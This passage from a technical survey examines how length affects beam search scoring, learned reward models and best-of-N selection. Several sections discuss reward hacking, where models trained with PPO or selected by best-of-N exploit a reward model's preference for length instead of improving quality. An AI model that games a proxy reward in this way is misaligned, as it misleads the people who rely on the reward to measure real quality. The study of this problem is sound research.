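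*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* replaces the fixed ratio with a small neural network that predicts the ratio for each sentence. It also proposes two ways to avoid tuning $r$. One sets the reward at each step to the average cost of the words then in the beam, up to the predicted length. The other, BP-Norm, borrows the brevity penalty from BLEU and treats the predicted length as the length of the reference:

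$$s(y) = \min\left(1 - \frac{L}{|y|},\, 0\right) + \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

With $L = 10$, A scores −2.5, B −0.7 and C −0.4. BP-Norm penalises only texts shorter than the predicted length. For longer texts it just divides by length, so C would still win if the search reached it.

### Rewarding coverage of the source

The corrections so far count tokens without checking what they contribute. A coverage term uses the attention weights to estimate whether the output has dealt with the whole input. In the version by Wu and colleagues, $p_{i,j}$ is the attention that output token $j$ pays to source word $i$:

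$$cp(x, y) = \beta \sum_{i} \log \min\Big(\sum_{j} p_{i,j},\, 1\Big)$$

A source word incurs no penalty once its total attention reaches 1. At a total of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3$\beta$. The formula assumes that every source word needs about one output token's worth of attention, and that the attention weights show which words the model has translated.

Suppose the source sentence in the example has eight words. A gives four of them a total attention of 0.95 each and the other four 0.05 each, while B and C cover all eight. The term then subtracts about 12.2$\beta$ from A's score and nothing from the other two. Adding the term to the plain sum makes B win once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.25. C gets no credit for attending to the same words again, so its repetitions only lower its score.

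The coverage term can also be combined with length normalisation. At $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, the settings Wu and colleagues normally used, A scores −6.13, B −5.83 and C −6.01, so B wins. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.6 makes C win. The coverage term itself gives no credit for repetition, but strong length normalisation can still reward it.

Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, designed a coverage term for speech. It counts the audio frames whose total attention exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

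$$\text{coverage}(x,y) = \sum_i \Big[\sum_j p_{i,j} > \tau\Big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of their recordings shows how much the correction must offset.

| Transcript | Recogniser | Language model | Total, with the language model at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | −34.5 | −108.5 | −88.8 |
| Missing the first part | −19.9 | −64.6 | −52.2 |
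| Empty | −12.5 | −3.5 | −14.3 |

With a beam of 100, the search found the transcript that was missing its beginning. At the typical reward of 1.5 per covered frame, the complete transcript would have to cover at least 25 more frames to outscore it.

Chorowski and Jaitly compared coverage with two other remedies. The first let the program end a transcript only when the end-of-text token was nearly as probable as the best alternative. This prevented early endings but not gaps in the middle, and it was not enough at large beam widths. The second rewarded length. Both the length reward and the coverage term gave better results as the beam widened, but the length reward led to more inserted words and a higher overall error rate.

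They didn't observe the looping that Bahdanau and colleagues had reported. They suggest that label smoothing explains the difference, because it lowers the probability the model assigns to every correct character. This is consistent with how the fixed reward works, since looping raises the total score only when the reward for a repeated character exceeds its negative log-probability. They did not test this explanation separately.

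*An analysis of incorporating an external language model into a sequence-to-sequence model* (2017) also prefers coverage to length normalisation or a word reward, because extra tokens on the same audio add nothing to the coverage term. But coverage doesn't penalise loops, so a repeated passage lowers the score only by the log-probability of its tokens. *Espresso* (2019), a speech recognition toolkit, therefore subtracts a penalty when a frame's total attention passes a second, higher threshold.

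Dividing by length or adding a fixed reward cannot change which unfinished candidates stay in the beam, since these are all equally long. But Chorowski and Jaitly recompute their coverage term at every step, so it can keep a candidate that would otherwise drop out.

### When the search may stop

Beam search needs a rule for when to stop looking for a better text than the finished ones it already has. When a text's score is the plain sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the score cannot rise as the text grows. Huang and colleagues prove that the search can therefore stop as soon as its best finished text scores at least as high as the best unfinished one in the beam.

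*Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) uses the same property to save computation. Its algorithm extends the highest-scoring partial text first, whatever its length, and stops when a complete text reaches the front of the queue. It returns the same text as ordinary beam search. In translation, it was about 30% faster, and about ten times faster with a beam of 500.

Length corrections break this rule, because a longer text may have a higher corrected score. The program then needs an upper limit on the corrected score an unfinished text could still reach. The safe rules below use $S_t$ for the highest likelihood score among the unfinished texts at step $t$, $s^*$ for the best corrected score among finished texts, and $R$ for the maximum length.

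| Correction | Stop when |
|---|---|
| None | $S_t \le s^*$ |
| Division by length | $S_t / R \le s^*$ |
| Fixed reward $r$ | $S_t + rR \le s^*$ |
| Reward limited to $L$ tokens | $S_t + rL \le s^*$ |

Suppose the search divides by length, allows up to 20 tokens and has just finished B with a score of −0.7. It can rule out an unfinished text only if that text's total is −14 or lower, since −14/20 = −0.7. The unfinished version of B, which later becomes C, has a total of −7, so the search must continue and finds C. With a fixed reward and no maximum length, the search can never safely stop. With the limited reward, $r = 0.6$ and $L = 10$, B has a corrected score of −1.0. The unfinished version can reach at most −7 + 6 = −1.0, so the search can stop immediately.

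A coverage term also complicates the rule, since covering more of the input can raise the score. But this gain is limited, because Google's term is at most zero and the count of covered frames cannot exceed the total number of frames in the recording.

Software often uses quicker stopping rules. In *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that common implementations use a first-come, first-served rule, which stops the search once the number of finished texts equals the beam width, whatever their scores. They propose an adjustable "patience factor" to control how deep the search goes. The current Transformers library uses the first-come, first-served rule when the user sets `early_stopping` to true. By default, it uses a heuristic that stops when a better candidate is very unlikely. A third option, "never", continues until no better candidate is possible.

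MindNLP, a library whose beam search code derives from the Transformers version, contains a comment that the stopping heuristic is not entirely accurate when `length_penalty` is positive. The code divides the total log-probability of the best unfinished text by its current length. Suppose that text has 8 tokens and a total of −10, which gives an average of −1.25, and the worst finished text kept so far scores −1.0. The search stops because −1.25 is lower, although twelve more tokens at −0.1 each would have raised the average to −0.56. Stopping here could lose a good long translation, but it could also avoid a repetitive one. The same length normalisation can therefore give different outputs under different stopping rules.

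### Results in translation

*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* compared the corrections on Chinese–English translation. Its test results below are for beams of about 40, except for the uncorrected search, which used a beam of 5.

| Method | BLEU | Output length ÷ reference length |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 32.9 | 0.87 |
| Division by length | 34.3 | 0.88 |
| Division by length, safe stopping rule | 35.1 | 0.91 |
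| Google's formula, α = β = 0.3 | 34.4 | 0.88 |
| Limited reward, fixed length ratio | 36.0 | 0.98 |
| Limited reward, predicted length | 36.1 | 0.97 |
| Limited reward, set automatically | 36.2 | 0.98 |
| BP-Norm | 36.2 | 0.99 |

Changing only the stopping rule improved the results of division by length by 0.9 BLEU points. The rule used the predicted length as the maximum $R$, so the search also had a rough estimate of how long the translation should be. In the example, with $R = 10$, the rule would end the search as soon as B was finished, and C would never appear. BP-Norm also needs this rule to avoid C, since its formula scores C higher than B.

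Dividing by length favours the overlong text in the example, but the translations it produced in this experiment were still 12% too short. A correction can only change which finished text is selected, and most of the texts the search had finished were probably short. The higher length ratio under the safe stopping rule fits this explanation.

BLEU penalises short output, which accounts for the gain in score. At a length ratio of 0.87, the brevity penalty removes about 14% of the score. Without it, the uncorrected system would score about 38 and the four methods with a limited reward or BP-Norm about 37. The words these four methods produced therefore matched the references slightly less often, and their whole advantage came from length. The improvement may still be real, because a translation that is 13% too short has probably left something out, possibly the hard words. But BLEU doesn't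 measure how much of the added text was useful.

The size of the reward mattered little in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Rewards between 1 and 1.5 per word all gave about 34.6 BLEU on development data, compared with 32.2 without one. On test data, a fixed reward without a limit scored 30.4, against 30.6 for the limited one. The looping seen in speech recognition is evidently not routine in translation. However, the system with the unlimited reward also stopped after a set number of finished texts, which restricts how long a repetition can run.

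Google's results favour coverage over length normalisation. On English–French development data, Wu and colleagues measured 30.3 BLEU with neither term. Length normalisation alone raised this to at most 31.2, while coverage alone gave 31.4 at every strength tested from 0.2 to 1. Adding length normalisation to coverage gave no further gain, and with both strengths set to 1, the score fell to 27.2, about three points below the score with neither. This drop may be partly because the formula divides the log-probability but not the coverage term. For a translation of 25 tokens, setting the length normalisation strength $\alpha$ to 1 divides the log-probability by 5, so coverage counts five times as much relative to it.

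### Do the corrections repair the model?

Length normalisation and length rewards change the search score but not the model's probabilities. The empty translation stays as probable as before, and the short outputs return when a developer switches the correction off. If the end-of-text token has too much probability, as Shi and colleagues found, the correction masks a fault that should be repaired in training. Eikema and Aziz argue instead that the probabilities are broadly right and the most probable text is the wrong target, in which case changing the score is reasonable.

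Wu and colleagues at Google refined their translation model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more probable. The reward measured overlap with a human translation and fell when the output was too short or too long. After this training, the best combination of length normalisation and coverage raised BLEU only from 32.0 to 32.2, a fifth of the earlier gain. They think the model had learned during the training to translate the whole sentence and no more. Training can therefore remove most of the need for a correction, which suggests that much of the fault was in the model.

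However, the refinement raised BLEU without improving human ratings. In a test on 500 sentences with combinations of eight models, the refined system scored 41.2 BLEU against 40.4 for the unrefined one, but human raters gave it 4.44 out of 6 against 4.46. The raters did not judge length separately, so we can't tell from this test whether the refined model was better at completing sentences or had adapted to the metric. Wu and colleagues left this training out of their experiments on Google's production data.

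Length normalisation and fixed rewards seem mainly to mask the problem. They offset an average loss per token and can't distinguish the six extra tokens that complete B from the ten that turn it into C. A length limit or a coverage term comes closer to fixing the problem, because it adds information about the input that the likelihood score doesn't use properly. These two methods work best when the input largely determines what the output should contain, as a recording or a source sentence does. A request for advice has no list of words that the answer must cover, and good answers to it vary widely in length.

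## Why do learned reward models favour long answers, or short ones?

The likelihood score favours short texts because each added token lowers it. A reward model's design has no such built-in length effect, so any preference for long or short answers comes from the training data, or from which patterns in the data are easiest to learn.

### Where the preference for length comes from

People comparing answers often choose the longer one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters find complex answers hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness, even when a short answer would be better. The reward model must compress everything the raters valued into a single score, and the survey argues that this compression preserves length more easily than a quality like conciseness.

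Training data often favours longer answers only slightly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the preferred answer in a pair was the longer one. The figure was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% in pairs from the technical forum Stack Exchange, where readers' upvotes decided the winner. It was highest, at 63.1%, in RLCD, which used no human raters. A language model wrote RLCD's preferred and rejected answers from different prompts, for example with an added request to be unhelpful, so human taste is not the only source of the preference for longer answers.

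Even a slight bias toward longer answers in the training data can produce a strong preference for length in the reward model. Suppose the answers in every training pair differ by 100 tokens and the longer one wins 60% of the time. A reward model that learned only from length would score the longer answer $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, higher. If the reward rises linearly with length, an answer that is 300 tokens longer gains 1.22 points and has a predicted 77% chance of winning. At 1,000 extra tokens, the prediction is 98%. Readers might well tire of an answer that long, but the training pairs contain no examples from which the model could learn this.

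Reward models learn more than length, though in 2023 it was sometimes not much more. On WebGPT, the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained matched the human choice 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer. When they sampled eight answers to each prompt, the correlation between reward and length within each set averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack Exchange. WebGPT's training pairs favoured longer answers the least, yet its correlation was the strongest, so the size of this preference in the training data does not predict how much the model will rely on length.

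To find out why, they tracked the gap in reward between the two answers in each training pair during training. For most pairs it stayed close to zero, which means the model learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model had usually given the longer answer the higher reward, whether or not the annotator had preferred it. The model seems to have learned mostly from a fairly small set of easy examples that length alone can explain.

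They also balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each size of length difference. On WebGPT the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, and on Stack Exchange from 0.55 to −0.09, which is good evidence that the imbalance had caused it. But the WebGPT model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. Part of that loss may be due to the smaller dataset, but it suggests the model had learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Preferred answers in that dataset may differ from rejected ones in other ways that correlate with length, such as how much help they offer, and balancing the token counts would not remove those differences.

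A reward model trained on labels from AI judges instead of human annotators may learn a length preference that people do not share. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which human and AI judges responded differently to length and content.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's preferences with models' preferences in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and had GPT-4o make each answer wordier. To cancel out side effects of rewriting, they compared the wordy version with a second rewrite that restored the original style. Three people, four reward models and three AI judges evaluated each pair. The models favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The experiment also covered list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Averaged over all five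 features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

All four reward models were trained on the same dataset, and its imbalances were again modest. For instance, annotators had chosen an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time, yet jargon was one of the two features on which the reward models' preferences differed most from people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn slight regularities in the data into much stronger preferences. The AI judges' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

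### How much of the reward gain came from length?

Singhal and colleagues also trained language models to maximise these learned rewards, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. They started from versions of LLaMA-7B and applied the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped the answers from before and after training by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens, and compared the average rewards within each group. Any gain within a group can't be due to length, apart from differences of under 20 tokens. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length.

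| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The first two shares are less certain than they look, because training lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained answers from both before and after it. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack Exchange the answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so there was less to gain by extending them.

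The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, which replaced the reward model with a formula that considers nothing except length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens, with $L$ set to 156, 250 and 120 for the three datasets. According to the judges in this experiment, training on this formula worked about as well as training on the learned reward, so a reward model built from tens of thousands of comparisons improved the answers no more than an instruction to write more would have. The judges were language models and may have favoured long answers.

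However, the judges' preferences depended on more than length. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 after training on the length formula, but won only 48% of the time. On RLCD they averaged 117 tokens, compared with 98, and won 52%. Removing the drift penalty from the length-only training also cut its win rates on these two datasets, to 53% and 51%, although the answers became much longer. Singhal and colleagues think the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to write fuller descriptions to reach the target length. If so, the "length-only" reward indirectly encouraged more content.

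*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measured the correlation between reward and length on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. It was about 0.39 for a reward model built on the language model BLOOMZ, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca. These figures pool answers to many prompts, so they are not comparable with the within-prompt correlations above. All three come from the same preference dataset, so the strength of the correlation depends on the underlying model as well as on the labels.

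Shen and colleagues describe length as a confounder because it influences annotators' choices and also correlates with the qualities they are supposed to judge. Testing on held-out pairs can miss a reward model's reliance on length, because the same annotators' habits shaped those pairs too. The problem becomes visible once training produces answers unlike any in the dataset. When they trained a summarisation model without the drift penalty, its summaries were more than four times as long as those from a model trained with it. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time, even though AI judges often favour long texts.

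### Is it a bias if longer answers say more?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length is only a surface factor and that judges respond to the amount of information in an answer. They split the quality that a judge $e$ sees in answer $z$ to instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

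$D$ is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, estimated with a measure of entropy. Longer answers usually have more information mass.

They tested the two parts separately, with GPT-4 as the judge and its own ordinary answers as the opponent. To add length without information, they pasted the same answer three times. The tripled answer lost more often than not, which would not be expected if the judge simply favoured long texts. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, as did illogical and toxic ones with about the same information mass as the originals. When they changed the instructions only to ask for concise or detailed answers, the detailed answers beat the originals and the originals beat the concise ones.

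Human judges agreed with this order. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers and against reference answers in the same 200-word length band as the answer being tested.

| Answers under test | GPT-4 judge, ordinary opponent | Human judges, ordinary opponent | Human judges, opponent of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
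| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

People disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did. When answers were compared with others of similar length, all three human win rates moved closer to 50%, so length, or the information that comes with it, explains much of the advantage. The remaining differences could come from other effects of the instructions or from length differences within a band.

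The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how much length contributes to the gains from a training method. Direct Preference Optimization made the answers of three TÜLU 2 models longer and raised their win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against opponents of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. By this measure, between a sixth and a third of the improvement depended on length, a much smaller share than for the reward gains on WebGPT.

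If Hu and colleagues are right, much of what researchers call length bias is not a bias in the strict sense, since quality isn't fixed when one answer says more than the other. They scored the concise, original and detailed answers with ten reward models, and all ten ranked detailed first and concise last. They themselves present this as evidence of length bias, but the detailed answers also contained more information, so a reward model that scored only information would have given the same ranking. Scores for the tripled answers would be a better test, because those answers add only tokens.

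This argument doesn't show that the judges are unbiased, though, because information can be useless to the reader. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the question was whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 575 words, while the human judge chose a much shorter one. The long answer may well have had more information mass, but the question did not need it. A judge that rewards information regardless of the question is biased, and in practice this looks much like a bias towards length.

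This may also explain why people preferred detailed answers in this experiment but not the wordier ones in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Hu and colleagues asked for all the relevant aspects of a topic, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened existing answers to short, simple questions. Their sample rewrite turns a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise into 41 words, adding that the exercise should last 30 minutes a day and that stress involves cortisol. These details are technically new information, but the longer version is harder to read, and someone who asked about the benefits may not want it.

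A more informative answer can also be wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies AI judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. It measures length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is correct minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is, and it measures informativeness bias similarly. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the paper raised the share of such pairs to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance. They did little better than a rule of always picking the more informative answer, which would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the modified data.

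Entropy can distinguish a detailed answer from a repetitive one, but it doesn't measure whether the details are true or whether the reader wanted them. Training a reward model on pairs where the more detailed answer usually won gives it little signal for telling true, wanted details from false or unwanted ones.

### Newer reward models that penalise verbosity

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select their training data to avoid it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that this can make reward models favour short answers instead. They tested five reward models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems whose correct solutions can be short or long.

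A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and one correct and one incorrect solution were selected, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be wordier, with an average of 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with both the concise and the verbose correct solutions. If verbosity had no effect, a reward model would pick the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

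None of the five models did. The oldest, a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect solutions of ordinary length. It chose the correct solution at a high rate when that solution was verbose. It was evidently choosing by length, which worked because the long solution was always the correct one in this half of the test. Its accuracy on this half alone would look like mathematical competence.

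Several of the newer models, which are among the best on current benchmarks, had the opposite fault. They picked the correct solution less often when it was verbose, and so sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a long correct one. Preferring the shorter of two correct solutions would be sensible, but preferring a wrong solution because it is shorter is overcorrection.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose responses. This is plausible, but the DeBERTa model also differs from the others in size and architecture, so the test cannot isolate the cause. The rewriting could also have introduced mistakes into some of the long solutions, which would then deserve lower scores. Tripling the length of a school mathematics solution also probably produces text unlike most of what these models saw in training.

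Reward and length can still be positively correlated in the same models. On the varied prompts of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected. A pooled correlation like this doesn't show that adding words to an answer would raise its reward. For Skywork-Llama-8B, adding words to a correct mathematics solution apparently lowered its reward.

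Recent reward models' scores correlate only weakly with length among ordinary samples for the same prompt. Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers per prompt and measured the correlation within each set, before applying their own method for removing the bias. The average absolute correlation across the five reward models was 0.10 on general instructions and 0.08 on GSM8K. The comparable figures from 2023 were 0.55 to 0.72. The prompts and language models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the early open reward models' strong preference for long answers does not seem typical of recent ones.

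### Scorers trained to count errors

Some learned scorers do not favour long texts in the first place. In machine translation, quality estimation models score a translation by comparing it with the source text, without a human reference. Developers use them to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate translations, as a reward model does in best-of-N. Many learn from human annotations that subtract points for each error. On a 100-point scale, a minor error subtracts 4 points and a major one 20.

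Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, ran two experiments on such scorers. The first used carefully revised professional translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as error-free. They scored the first segment of each document (one or two sentences), then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. The score should stay level because each step adds only correct text, but all six scorers gave the five-segment passages lower scores than the single segments in every language.

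The second experiment kept the content fixed. A language model paraphrased translations of the same passage, and two professional translators independently judged each pair of paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues kept the 1,759 pairs that both translators judged equal in quality, and recorded how often each scorer favoured the shorter version. In the table, the judges are general language models that list a translation's errors, and a dash means the scorer was not in that experiment.

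| Scorer | Points lost from one to five segments | Favours shorter paraphrase, from English | Favours shorter paraphrase, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | – | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B judge | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B judge | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 judge, fine-tuned | 1.7–5.3 | – | – |
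| Gemini 2.5 Pro judge | 1.8–8.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judge | – | 40.6% | 42.2% |

MetricX-24 thus treated the longer passages as if they contained one or two more minor errors. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues examined human-scored translations of the kind used to train it. Longer texts received perfect scores less often, so the model was trained on few error-free long passages and learned to predict errors in long text. Larger models did not reliably reduce the bias. In the paraphrase test from English, the three sizes of MetricX-24 chose the shorter version 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% of the time, and the largest model chose it most often.

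They then trained a version to predict errors per unit of length and multiplied its prediction by the length. This made the decline smaller for passages of more than three segments, while agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original's. The result supports the explanation that scarce training examples cause the decline, though it doesn't prove they are the only cause.

Part of the decline may be justified, because the scorer isn't told that a passage is flawless. If one sentence in ten usually contains a minor error, the expected total penalty is higher for ten sentences than for two, so a well-calibrated estimate should fall as the passage grows. The size of the justified decline depends on how good the translations usually are. Zhang and colleagues accept that a slight decline is reasonable but consider the observed one far too large, especially for the language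 model judges.

That justification does not apply to the paraphrases, because both versions translate the same source. The preferences between paraphrases are smaller and less consistent. With roughly 850 to 900 pairs in each direction, chance could move a percentage by about three points. The clearest cases are therefore MetricX-24 from English and CometKiwi into English, which favour short translations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both directions, which favours long ones. The Llama and Qwen judges are close to neutral, even though both scored the longer passages lower in the first experiment.

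A scorer can therefore give lower scores to texts with more sentences even if the wordiness of each sentence does not affect its scores. Which of these effects matters depends on how developers use the scorer. A program that picks among translations of one passage is affected mainly by how the scorer ranks shorter and longer paraphrases, so it would tend to pick shorter translations with MetricX-24 and longer ones with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that removes everything below a fixed score from a dataset is affected by the penalty on longer passages, and would remove good translations of long documents more often than equally good translations of short ones.

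## How does picking the highest-reward answer change length?

If longer answers tend to get higher rewards, the answer that best-of-N returns will on average be longer than an ordinary sample, and the difference will usually grow with the number of samples, N.

### The expected length of the winner

Suppose that reward and length follow a joint normal distribution among the answers to one prompt, with correlation $\rho$. Length has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $Z$ is an answer's reward in standard deviations from the average. The length of an answer is then

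$$L = \mu + \rho\,\sigma Z + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal variable independent of the reward. Best-of-N picks the answer with the largest $Z$ and ignores $\varepsilon$, which therefore still averages zero among the winners. This leaves

$$E[L_{\text{winner}}] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\, m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The table gives the added length when $\sigma$ is 100 tokens.

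| N | $m_N$ | Added tokens, ρ = 0.10 | Added tokens, ρ = 0.30 | Added tokens, ρ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 10 | 31 | 74 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 46 | 111 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 | 75 | 181 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 32 | 97 | 233 |

Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT in 2023, and Fein and colleagues found an average strength of 0.10 on general instructions in 2026. A negative correlation of the same size makes the highest-reward answer shorter by the same amount. The effect grows slowly with the number of samples, N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) approximates the maximum's growth by $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Doubling the length added at N = 100 would take about two million samples.

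The longer answers may be better, so the formula doesn't show that quality fell. Suppose, though, that the reward is true quality plus a fixed bonus per token, and that length is independent of quality. Length then accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the winner's gain in reward, which is 9% at a correlation of 0.3 and 52% at 0.72. More samples still improve quality, but the gain is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times what the same scorer would achieve without the bonus, or 95% and 69% of it at those correlations. Quality falls with N only if the normal assumption fails somewhere.

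### Where the normal assumption fails

Real lengths cannot be negative, often have a long upper tail and stop at a token limit. The relationship between length and reward may also be nonlinear, for example if a reward model gives higher scores to fuller answers up to a point and then lower scores to rambling ones.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an exact formula that needs no normal distribution. They apply it to quality, but the derivation works for any property of an answer. Let $\ell(u)$ be the average length of answers whose reward is at quantile $u$ for their prompt, so that $u = 0.99$ means a higher reward than 99% of samples. Then

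$$E[L_{\text{winner}}] = \int_0^1 \ell(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As N grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. At N = 64, about half of all selected answers come from the top 1% of rewards, while a correlation between reward and length mostly reflects the other 99%.

Suppose answers in the top 1% by reward average 600 tokens and the rest average 300. If rewards are normal and lengths within each group have a standard deviation of 100, the correlation between reward and length is about 0.08. At N = 100, the normal formula predicts 20 extra tokens, but the exact formula gives 187. A weak correlation therefore doesn't rule out a large shift in length at high N.

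For small N, the normal formula can be a reasonable guide. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, covers 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The longest candidate was chosen for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and chosen answers were 7.5% longer than rejected ones. Under the normal model, a within-prompt correlation of about 0.3 would make the longest answer win that often. The pooled correlation across prompts was similar, at 0.31. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which is consistent with the 9% share calculated above.

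The formula does worse on the results in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). *RRM* compares an ordinary reward model with a "robust" one trained to ignore features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length and formatting. Both picked from answers that the same language model gave to prompts from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for differences in length.

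| Reward model | N | Average characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 3,072 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| Ordinary | 64 | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| Robust | 8 | 1,770 | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| Robust | 64 | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |

The choice of reward model changed the average length by about 1,300 characters at N = 8. The gap was slightly narrower at N = 64, although the normal formula predicts that it should have been 65% wider. The ordinary reward model may give little extra reward for length among answers that are already long, or eight samples may usually include one that is almost as long as any the language model produces for that prompt. The robust model's average length is identical to the character at N = 8 and N = 64, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

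The ordinary reward model selected much longer answers, but both win rates rose with N for both reward models, so these figures show no sign that 64 samples were too many.

### When do more samples reduce quality?

Overoptimisation, often called reward hacking, begins when a higher N raises the reward but lowers true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that whether an imperfect reward leads to this depends on how its errors relate to the answers that selection favours.

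Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far best-of-N's expected quality can fall below that of a good alternative. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\epsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\epsilon^2}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, $C$ is large when the language model rarely produces good answers, and $\epsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary samples. As N grows, the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but also more likely to contain an answer the reward model overrates, which increases the second.

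The second term can grow so much because errors on rare answers hardly affect an average. In an earlier example, one sample in fifty ran 300 tokens over the usual length and gained three undeserved points. Such samples add only 0.18 to the mean squared error, but best-of-100 has an 87% chance of drawing at least one. The bound describes the worst case, so it does not predict that quality will fall with any particular reward model.

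Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state that as N grows, quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their claim that quality can change direction at most once, whatever the true reward, is too general. Suppose an answer is good only if its reward is in the top 1% or between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The highest-reward answer is then good 41% of the time at N = 1, 42% at N = 2, 12% at N = 10 and 63% at N = 100, so quality changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, that quality changes direction no more often as N grows than it does as reward rank rises. A developer who stops adding samples at the first decline may therefore stop too early, unless quality has a single peak when plotted against reward rank.

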